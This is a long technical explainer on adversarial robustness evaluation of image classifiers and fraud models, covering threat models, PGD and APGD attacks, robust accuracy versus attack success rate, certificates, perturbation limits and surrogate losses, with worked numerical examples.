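# Attack Budgets and Target Selection in Adversarial Robustness Evaluation

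## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests a machine-learning model by deliberately changing its inputs, within stated limits, and counting how many the model still gets right. Ordinary accuracy is measured on unaltered inputs. The two results can differ widely because the changes that cause errors are rare among random changes but often easy to find by deliberate search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

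Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers. An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that the model misclassifies it. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make the classifier label it a dog, even though any person still sees a cat. Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups independently described this weakness in 2013, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example".

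### The threat model

The "stated limits" come from a threat model, which defines what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. A claim of robustness means little without one, because an attacker could always succeed by replacing the cat photograph with a picture of a dog, and a defender could dismiss any successful attack by saying its changes were not allowed.

The attacker usually wants any wrong answer, and sometimes a particular one. For images, the evaluator usually limits the size of the change the attacker may make, choosing a norm to measure it and a perturbation limit ε that it may not exceed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour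 values each has 3,072 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 is a change of about 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2, while shifting one value by 0.5 is a change of 0.5 in both. The first change is smaller under ℓ∞ but larger under ℓ2, so a limit is meaningful only if its norm is stated.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can send inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters. Most evaluations are white-box even when the expected attacker is an outsider. Carlini and colleagues justify this with a principle from cryptography, that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret.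 A system that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

### How an attack searches

Once the threat model is fixed, an attack searches the allowed region around an image for a point that the model misclassifies. Misclassification is yes-or-no, and a tiny change to a correctly classified image nearly always leaves it correctly classified, so the search has no slope to follow. Attacks therefore maximize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the yes-or-no outcome. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. If a change lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.55, the prediction stays right, but the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.60, which indicates progress toward misclassification.

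The loss is an imperfect stand-in for misclassification. With ten classes, an image whose true class has probability 0.45 is still classified correctly if the other nine share the rest evenly, and its loss is 0.80. An image whose true class has probability 0.48 is misclassified if a single rival has the remaining 0.52, yet its loss is only 0.73.

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made common. (The name says descent, though the attack climbs the loss.) For an ℓ∞ limit, one iteration is

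xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Here xₖ is the current image, y is the true label, L is the surrogate loss and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It is computed as in training, but with respect to the pixels, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change. This suits ℓ∞, which limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another.

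Proj, the projection, returns the image to the allowed region after every step. Under ℓ∞ it is simple clipping: a pixel whose original value is p and whose proposed new value is q becomes

min( max(q, p − ε, 0), p + ε, 1 )

where 0 and 1 are the ends of the pixel range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. Four steps take the pixel to 0.531. The fifth would take it to 0.539, and the projection sets it back to 0.531, where it stays unless the gradient turns round. Had the pixel started at 0.990, the range would have stopped it at 1.

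Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, so pixels with more influence move further. If the total change δ from the original image is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂ to shrink it to length ε. The attack then clips the image to the pixel range.

The loss surface has many separate peaks, so where PGD ends up depends on where it starts. It usually starts at a random point in the allowed region, and evaluators often add restarts, which are new runs on the same image from other starting points. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe the procedure as two nested loops, with restarts in the outer loop and iterations in the inner one. The search can stop as soon as any iterate is misclassified.

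### Counting the survivors

The headline figure comes from running the attack on every test image. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and during the attacks that were run. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds, where the attempted inputs are usually those the model originally classified correctly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines both quantities this way.

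Suppose a model correctly classifies 930 of 1,000 test images, and an attack causes it to misclassify 220 of those 930. The model still classifies 710 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 710/1,000, or 71.0%. The attack success rate is 220/930, or 23.7%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because the 70 images the model misclassified before the attack count against robust accuracy but are excluded from the success rate.

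Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two models differently. A second model that classifies 800 of the same images correctly and loses 150 of them to the attack has a success rate of 18.8%, which looks better than the first model's 23.7%, but its robust accuracy of 65.0% is worse. A low success rate may only mean that the model had already failed on the difficult images. Some papers, as Carlini and colleagues note, also count any change of prediction as a success, even on images the model had already misclassified, which changes the denominator.

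### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Evaluators want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists anywhere in the allowed region. The measured 71.0% is an upper bound on this share for the 1,000 images tested. Each of the 220 broken images is proven vulnerable, because anyone can check that the changed image lies within the limit and that the model misclassifies it. For the 710 survivors, PGD found no adversarial example along the paths it searched, but one may exist elsewhere in the region. If adversarial examples exist for 40 of the survivors, the true figure is 67.0%; if none exist, it is 71.0%.

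An evaluation cannot test every allowed change to an image. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a small image could take only the 17 whole-step values from −8/255 to +8/255 around its original, there would be about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to check. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

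Mądry and colleagues had some grounds to hope that a thorough enough search would close the gap in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, and they invited others to attack it. Gowal and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 44.03% by running PGD with different surrogate losses on different restarts. The drop of about two points is modest and suggests that the original evaluation was fairly accurate, but the 100,000 restarts, which all used one loss, had not revealed that a stronger attack was possible.

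Other evaluations were much further off, which is why the practice needs rules. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of nine defences from a single 2018 conference and partly broke a seventh. All seven were cases of gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen later defences, almost all of which had already faced attacks meant to be tailored to them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in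 all but two cases.

### Certificates and the lower bound

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no change within a given size can alter the prediction, so a better search for such a change cannot overturn it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains a kind that needs only a single run of the model. Suppose engineers have built a network so that an input change of ℓ2 size r can move the vector of logits by at most r. The gap between any two logits can then shrink by at most √2 · r. If the winning logit leads the runner-up by 1.0, no change smaller than 1/√2, about 0.71, can alter the prediction.

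A robustness certificate proves only that a model's prediction will not change under the allowed perturbations. The prediction may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the images that are both certified and correctly classified.

Networks without a design of this kind need a separate program, called a verifier, to certify their predictions. Settling every case exactly is NP-complete for common networks, as Brau and colleagues point out, so the running time can increase steeply with network size. Most verifiers instead compute an upper bound on how far any wrong class's logit could rise above the true class's logit inside the allowed region. If the bound is below zero, the image is certified as robust. If it is above zero, the image may have a real weakness, or the bound may just be loose. A robust image goes uncertified when its bound is too loose, so the certified share is a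 lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

If a verifier certified 520 of the 930 correctly classified images in the example above, the true figure would lie between 52.0% and 71.0%, with 190 images undecided. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports such an interval for a network that classifies handwritten digits. One verifier certified 14% of the inputs, a slower and tighter one certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%, against an upper bound of 48%. The interval can also be too wide to be of much use. For a text model facing synonym substitution, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a certified share of 0% and an accuracy under attack of about 50%, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

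A single adversarial example inside a certified region refutes the certificate, as Jung and Szyller observe. But a reported robust accuracy of 71.0% already means that the model fails on 29% of the images, so one new adversarial example does not refute it. If the example fools the model on an image previously counted as robust, the figure falls by a tenth of a point.

### Three things called "budget"

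The literature uses the word "budget" for at least three quantities. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses "perturbation budget" for ε and "query budget" for the number of forward and backward passes an attack may run through the model. NIST, however, uses "query" for a request that an outsider sends to a model to read its prediction. Clearer names for the three quantities are perturbation limit, compute budget (counted in passes) and target calls.

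A white-box PGD attack with 100 iterations and five restarts uses about 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image, 1,000 in total, and makes no target calls because the evaluator has direct access to the model. A black-box attacker who sends 1,000 requests to somebody else's server makes 1,000 target calls and receives no gradients. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 calls, and keeping that number down is the main difficulty for such attackers, whereas a white-box evaluator can often run another thousand passes with a little more computer time.

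The three also affect the result differently. Raising ε enlarges the allowed region, which changes the quantity being measured and can lower the true robust accuracy. A cap on target calls is also part of the threat model, because it limits what the attacker can do. The compute budget of a white-box evaluation does not change the true robust accuracy, only how close the search comes to it. If reported robust accuracy drops after an evaluator adds restarts at the same ε, the earlier number was too high.

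## Choosing the norm and the perturbation limit

Evaluators must choose the norm and the perturbation limit before they run an attack, and most adopt customary values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers on public leaderboards, with limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a larger collection of higher-resolution photographs. Scionis and colleagues add a limit of 12 for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all values.

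### What the customary limits allow

Computers usually store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 64 and 200 could become 128, 56 and 208, and every other pixel could change by as much at the same time.

The three CIFAR-10 limits allow very different changes to an image's 3,072 values:

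| Norm | Limit | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest possible change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 steps | about 127 steps |
| ℓ1 | 12 | 1 step | 255 steps |

The ℓ∞ limit allows the most change to an attacker who adds faint noise everywhere, and the ℓ1 limit to one who alters a few values heavily, as twelve values can each cross the whole range under ℓ1. A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to the other. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model that was trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. Its robust accuracy was 66.5% at the ℓ∞ limit and 64.2% at the ℓ2 limit, but only 9.1% at the ℓ1 limit.

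Image size also matters when choosing an ℓ2 limit. Scionis and colleagues use a limit of 3.0 for ImageNet, which comes to about 2/255 per value when spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but about 1/255 if the image is twice as wide and twice as high. The ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately, so Croce and colleagues keep 4/255 for every ImageNet model, whatever resolution it takes.

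Evaluators can also combine norms. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept an ℓ1 limit and added a cap on the change to any single value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success, so the large changes these attacks had been making to single values were unnecessary for most of their success. Results varied more for models trained on adversarial examples, so no single cap suits every model.

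Researchers choose the usual perturbation limits largely by precedent. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, on the understanding that a change within the limit should not alter the true label. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) searched the literature for the reasons behind such values and found none. Of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one limit.

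### When the change alters what a person sees

At 8/255, people can sometimes see the change. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs side by side and either picked the altered one or answered that the two were the same. At 4/255 they were right 35% of the time, about as often as by guessing. At 8/255 they were right 61% of the time, and at 16/255 they mostly spotted the change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares attacks at 8/255 with ordinary image edits, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The attacks scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy.

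A visible change does not always alter the right answer. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit after ℓ∞ noise of 0.3. But noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The distance between classes in a dataset limits how large the perturbation can usefully be. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes and found 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Once the perturbation limit reaches half that distance, no classifier can be robust on both images, because the image midway between them is within the limit of both and can receive only one label. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for traffic signs, which is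 barely above the 8/255 customarily used for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure does not prove that perturbations of 8/255 preserve an image's class, since an image can become unrecognizable long before it turns into another image from the dataset.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs that attacks limited to 8/255 can change what an image shows. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 73.7% and collected the 2,629 test images it misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object, and others seemed to show an object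 of the wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

Three people from one research team are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so coarse that people misread some of the originals. But all three did markedly worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so coarseness cannot be the whole explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, invalid images are a bigger problem for the most robust models, and a model that scored 100% at 8/255 would give answers that people would call wrong.

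### The robustness-perturbation curve

A single limit also leaves open how a model behaves at every other limit. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the whole range instead. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets it wrong. For N test images, the robustness-perturbation curve is

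ρ(ε) = (1/N) · (number of images with d(x) > ε)

The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε is 0 and can only fall as ε grows.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change to each image instead of working within a fixed limit, so one run gives the whole curve. For each ε, the evaluator counts the images whose distance exceeds it. With PGD, the evaluator can estimate these distances by running a binary search over ε for each image. Either attack may miss the smallest change and report a larger one, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

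If measured robust accuracy rises as the perturbation limit increases, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger limit, because the larger region contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network for reading marks on ballots whose measured robust accuracy was 0% at a limit of 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255.

Curves matter most when they cross. Suppose that, on the same five images, the smallest changes that fool model A are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 10 steps of 1/255. For model B they are 0, 3, 11, 13 and 18 steps. Their robust accuracies are then:

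| ε | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

An evaluator who chooses 4/255 will prefer A, and one who chooses 8/255 will prefer B.

The ranking of real models can also change with the perturbation limit. Risse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on adversarial examples and the other trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss. At a limit of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the higher robust accuracy, 62% against 57%. At 8/255, it had 8% and the other network had 27%. They also proved that for any two disjoint finite sets of limits, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every limit in the first set and the other at every limit in the second, so robust accuracy curves can cross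 any number of times. The proof uses artificial data, so it does not show how often crossings happen in practice.

In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 published models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each, and recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places across those values. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two.

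The ImageNet result is the weaker of the two. At 4/255 the top three models were within one percentage point, so a different sample of 1,000 images could easily reverse their order. Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of models under ℓ∞ whose order changed only beyond the customary limit, which suggests that most of the ℓ∞ reordering involves smaller changes. Moves of five places or more among 20 models are harder to explain as near-ties.

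### Ranking models by the whole curve

To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI. They first build a "defence frontier", the curve of an imaginary model that matches, on each image, whichever real model in the pool is hardest to fool. The index is then

DOI(model) = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

An image with distance d adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 up to d, so the area under the curve is the average distance. In the example above, A's distances add up to 35 and B's to 45. The larger of the two distances for each image is 5, 6, 11, 13 and 18, which add up to 53. A therefore scores 35/53, or 66%, and B scores 45/53, or 85%.

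These scores depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose someone adds a model C that fails after 25 steps on the first image and after two steps on four others. The frontier total rises from 53 to 73, and the scores of A and B drop to 48% and 62%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because all the scores have the same denominator. In effect, the DOI ranks models by their average distance to an adversarial example, a figure that Carlini and colleagues had already recommended for attacks without a fixed limit.

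The choice of attacks can change the order as well as the scores. A stronger attack may find much smaller changes for one model and hardly any for another. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that these do not faithfully evaluate defences that hide or block gradients. (The paper also covers how to combine attacks within a compute budget, and uses an Attack Optimality Index to compare them.)

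The index also counts every step of ε equally. B beats A in the example because it resists changes of 11 to 18 steps on some images, which doesn't help a user concerned only with changes of up to 4. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, two real models had robust accuracies of 71.1% and 58.9% at the customary limit of 0.5, yet the second had a slightly higher DOI (60.4% against 59.5%). The area may also include changes large enough to alter the right answer, where resisting the attack is no longer desirable. The DOI avoids the choice of a single ε, but the range it averages over still has to be justified.

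### The case for one agreed limit

A shared limit makes results comparable. Croce and colleagues could put more than 120 evaluations on their leaderboards because all the models on a given leaderboard faced the same limit, usually the one their developers had trained for. A shared limit also prevents authors from picking whichever ε favours their own model. If developers claim robustness only up to a stated ε, a fair test of that claim must stay within it, as Carlini and colleagues insist.

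Computing time is another reason for testing at a single limit. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to test one CIFAR-10 model at one limit. Repeating the run at ten limits could take days. Minimum-norm attacks avoid the repetition, but Risse and colleagues found that good robustness curves still take a lot of computation for large models and datasets.

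An agreed limit has a drawback, because developers can train to it. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models, one for handwritten digits and one for images of clothing, bent at about the limit used in training. They took this as a possible sign that training had pushed the models' errors just past the limit. A fixed ε works well as a common headline figure if evaluators also report the curve, which shows results at smaller and larger values of ε.

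### Limits outside images

The values in a loan application, unlike those in an image, do not share one scale. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested fraud and credit-risk models on four public financial datasets with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. Each numerical column was first rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation, so the limit allows a shift of up to a tenth of a standard deviation in every column. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $8,000 and incomes one of $60,000, the attacker could change a loan amount by up to $800 and an income by up to $6,000. The limit does not account for what either false figure would cost the attacker or how likely the lender is to check it, so Zeng and colleagues call it a stress test, not a model of economic cost.

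The limit suits categorical features even less well. The models receive card type as several columns, with a 1 for the correct type and a 0 for each of the others. A shift of 0.1 could change the Visa column from 1 to 0.9, which doesn't describe any card a payment system would accept. A real fraudster could use a different type of card, but that would change two columns by 1.0 each and exceed the limit.

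The rules for a valid record can matter more than ε. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loan data in three ways, all with ε set to 0.1. An unrestricted attack, with invalid records discarded afterwards, left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's prediction. When the attack recomputed the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term after every step, the average rose to 2,071.0. It rose to 2,832.3 when they also confined the attack to fields that a borrower can influence. This extra restriction probably helped because it left the other fields intact, so that every record was valid instead of 78%.

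The first figure is little evidence about the model's safety, because that attack did not search for valid records. Shirian and colleagues saw the same effect with their caps on images. Enforcing the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished image.

Restricting the attacker to certain fields can also protect a model. On a dataset of online payments, the same restriction cut the number of valid, successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's reliance mainly on fields the attacker can't control.

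### What to report

An evaluator should state the norm, the limit and the scale of the data together, since "ε = 8" on a scale of 0 to 255 is the same limit as 8/255 on a scale of 0 to 1. If the field has a customary limit, the headline figure should use it, accompanied by a curve of accuracy against ε. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%, which also tests whether the attack works. When two models' curves cross, the evaluator should report the ε where they cross and state whether smaller or larger limits matter for the intended use. A claim of general robustness needs results under more than one norm.

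The evaluator should give a reason for the perturbation limit, even if the limit is customary. For images, the evaluator can show people a sample of the successful adversarial examples at the chosen ε and report how many they still assign to the original class. For financial records and similar data, the report should list the fields that an attacker can change and the rules that a valid record must satisfy, and the attack should apply both constraints during its search. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the number of valid, successful attacks alongside the loss in predictive performance. If the evaluator can estimate what a change would cost the attacker, a limit in money is easier to defend than one in standard deviations. Whether real attackers would stay within any such limit is a separate question about the security of the deployed system.

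## Setting the loss, step size and iterations of one attack

After fixing the norm and ε, an evaluator who runs PGD must still choose a surrogate loss, a step size and a number of iterations. Poor choices can make measured robust accuracy far too high. On one published CIFAR-10 model, changing only the loss lowered this accuracy from 79% to 40%.

### Three surrogate losses

In terms of the logits z, the cross-entropy loss for an image of true class y is

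CE = −z_y + log( Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) )

It depends on every logit, which is how it came to rate a correctly classified image above a misclassified one in the earlier ten-class example. The margin loss compares only the true class with its strongest rival:

Margin = max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) − z_y

The margin loss is negative while the model's prediction is right and positive once it is wrong. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used it in a 2017 attack.

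Croce and Hein proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −( z_y − max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. It lies between −1 and 0 while the model is correct. Because of the denominator, the loss is higher at points where the top two logits are close and the third is much lower, which is where the prediction is close to changing.

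Suppose a model has three classes and the first is correct. Multiplying all its logits by 10 or 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but has very different effects on the three losses:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

### How large logits hide the gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, where pᵢ is the probability of class i:

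∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the weights are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. A PGD step therefore lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, mostly the runner-up's.

For logits of 40, 20 and 0, the true class has a probability of 0.999999998, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit floating point. The first weight becomes exactly zero, so the gradient no longer lowers the true class's logit. For logits of 400, 200 and 0, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, so all the weights become zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move, however many iterations it runs. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies these two effects, rounding and underflow, as the main reasons why attacks that use cross-entropy overestimate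 robustness.

The DLR loss avoids this problem because scaling the logits multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The margin loss and its gradient grow with the logits, but ℓ∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this growth matters only if the values overflow or underflow.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary accuracy of 81.3%. A 100-iteration PGD attack with cross-entropy was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues later ran 100-iteration attacks on the same model with several losses, and measured a robust accuracy of 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.07% with the margin loss.

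### Choosing among the losses

DLR is unaffected by rescaling, but other losses are stronger on some models. On all 15 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested under ℓ∞, the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR, usually by less than a point. Cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than both on three of the 15. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models and found DLR the safer choice, because the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

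Cross-entropy also remains useful for randomised models, whose prediction for the same image can vary from run to run. An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary may fail on the next run. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first misclassification. Cross-entropy was the best single loss on the randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested.

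An evaluator can also modify cross-entropy instead of replacing it. Yu and colleagues divide all logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient, and then apply cross-entropy. In the example above, all three rows become 2, 1 and 0. An earlier version of this loss beat plain cross-entropy on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. The 2025 version adds a scaling factor, recomputed at every iteration to minimise the rounding error, but this lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.2 points. On 14 of the models, one 100-iteration run came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result. On the other model, it left robust accuracy at 47.05%, compared with 39.76% for AutoAttack, so reducing the rounding error does not prevent every failure.

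A fourth loss takes the margin between probabilities instead of logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, call their method the Probability Margin Attack, or PMA, and define its loss as

PM = max(pᵢ for i ≠ y) − p_y

The gradient of this loss resembles that of cross-entropy far from the decision boundary, where the strongest wrong class has a low probability, and following it raises the scores of several wrong classes at once. At the boundary, the true class and the strongest wrong class have equal probability, and the gradient points in the same direction as that of the ordinary margin loss. The attack can therefore explore several wrong classes early on and concentrate on one as it nears the boundary.

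Xie and colleagues tested 29 leading models from the RobustBench leaderboards. With the rest of the attack unchanged, the probability margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points compared with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin loss. The average reduction on ImageNet was 1.22 points.

Some of that gain disappears when the rest of the attack is stronger. The full PMA uses only half of the loss for its first 25 iterations, either raising the rival's probability or lowering the true class's, and the whole loss for the remaining 75. An earlier attack has the same two stages but uses the ordinary margin. On the 11 ImageNet models, PMA beat it by an average of about 0.3 points.

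Like cross-entropy, the PM loss has a gradient that vanishes when the true class's probability reaches 1. Evaluators can learn little about this weakness from the RobustBench models, because the leaderboards list defences that have held up under AutoAttack. For an unfamiliar model, they should add at least one run with a loss that works directly on the logits.

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switch between losses during a single PGD run. On all 25 models they tested, this gave a stronger attack than using any one of the losses throughout. Every run had 100 iterations and no restarts, so the gain did not come from extra computation.

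### Why PGD with a fixed step stalls

Under ℓ∞, ordinary PGD moves each pixel by the full step size α at every iteration, even when the pixel is already close to its best value. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 5/255 above its original value, and α is 2/255. Starting from the original value, PGD moves the pixel to 2/255, 4/255 and then 6/255 above it. After that, the pixel alternates between 4/255 and 6/255 and never reaches 5/255, however many iterations PGD runs.

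A very small step avoids this overshooting but explores little. With α = ε/100, 100 iterations in the same direction move a pixel by only ε, half the width of its allowed range. The attack is then likely to climb the peak nearest its starting point.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better final results. PGD without momentum stalled in much the same way. An attack reported with 1,000 iterations may therefore be no stronger than one with 50.

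Shrinking the step size during the run helps. Antoniou and colleagues' review of earlier attacks describes some schedules that cut the step tenfold at two fixed points and others that lower it smoothly from 2ε to zero. PMA uses a smooth schedule in each of its two stages. All these schedules shrink the step at the same rate on every image, whether or not the loss is still rising.

### How APGD sets its own step size

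Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size to the iteration budget and the progress on each image. Croce and Hein designed it so that the user chooses only the number of iterations.

The initial step size η is 2ε. Each pixel's allowed range is 2ε wide, so under ℓ∞ a step of this size reaches one end of the range from anywhere inside it. After the first iteration, which is an ordinary PGD step, every update has two parts:

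u = Proj( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + 0.75 · (u − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The first line is a normal PGD step. The second moves three-quarters of the way to the point that step reaches and adds a quarter of the previous move. This added term, called momentum, keeps the large early steps from reversing completely whenever the gradient changes sign.

Suppose ε = 8/255 and the last iteration moved a pixel from 2/255 to 4/255 above its original value. If the gradient still points upward, the normal step would carry the pixel to 20/255, and the projection reduces this to 8/255. The update then adds two amounts to the current 4/255: three-quarters of the distance from 4/255 to 8/255, which is 3/255, and a quarter of the previous move, which is 0.5/255. The pixel ends up at 7.5/255.

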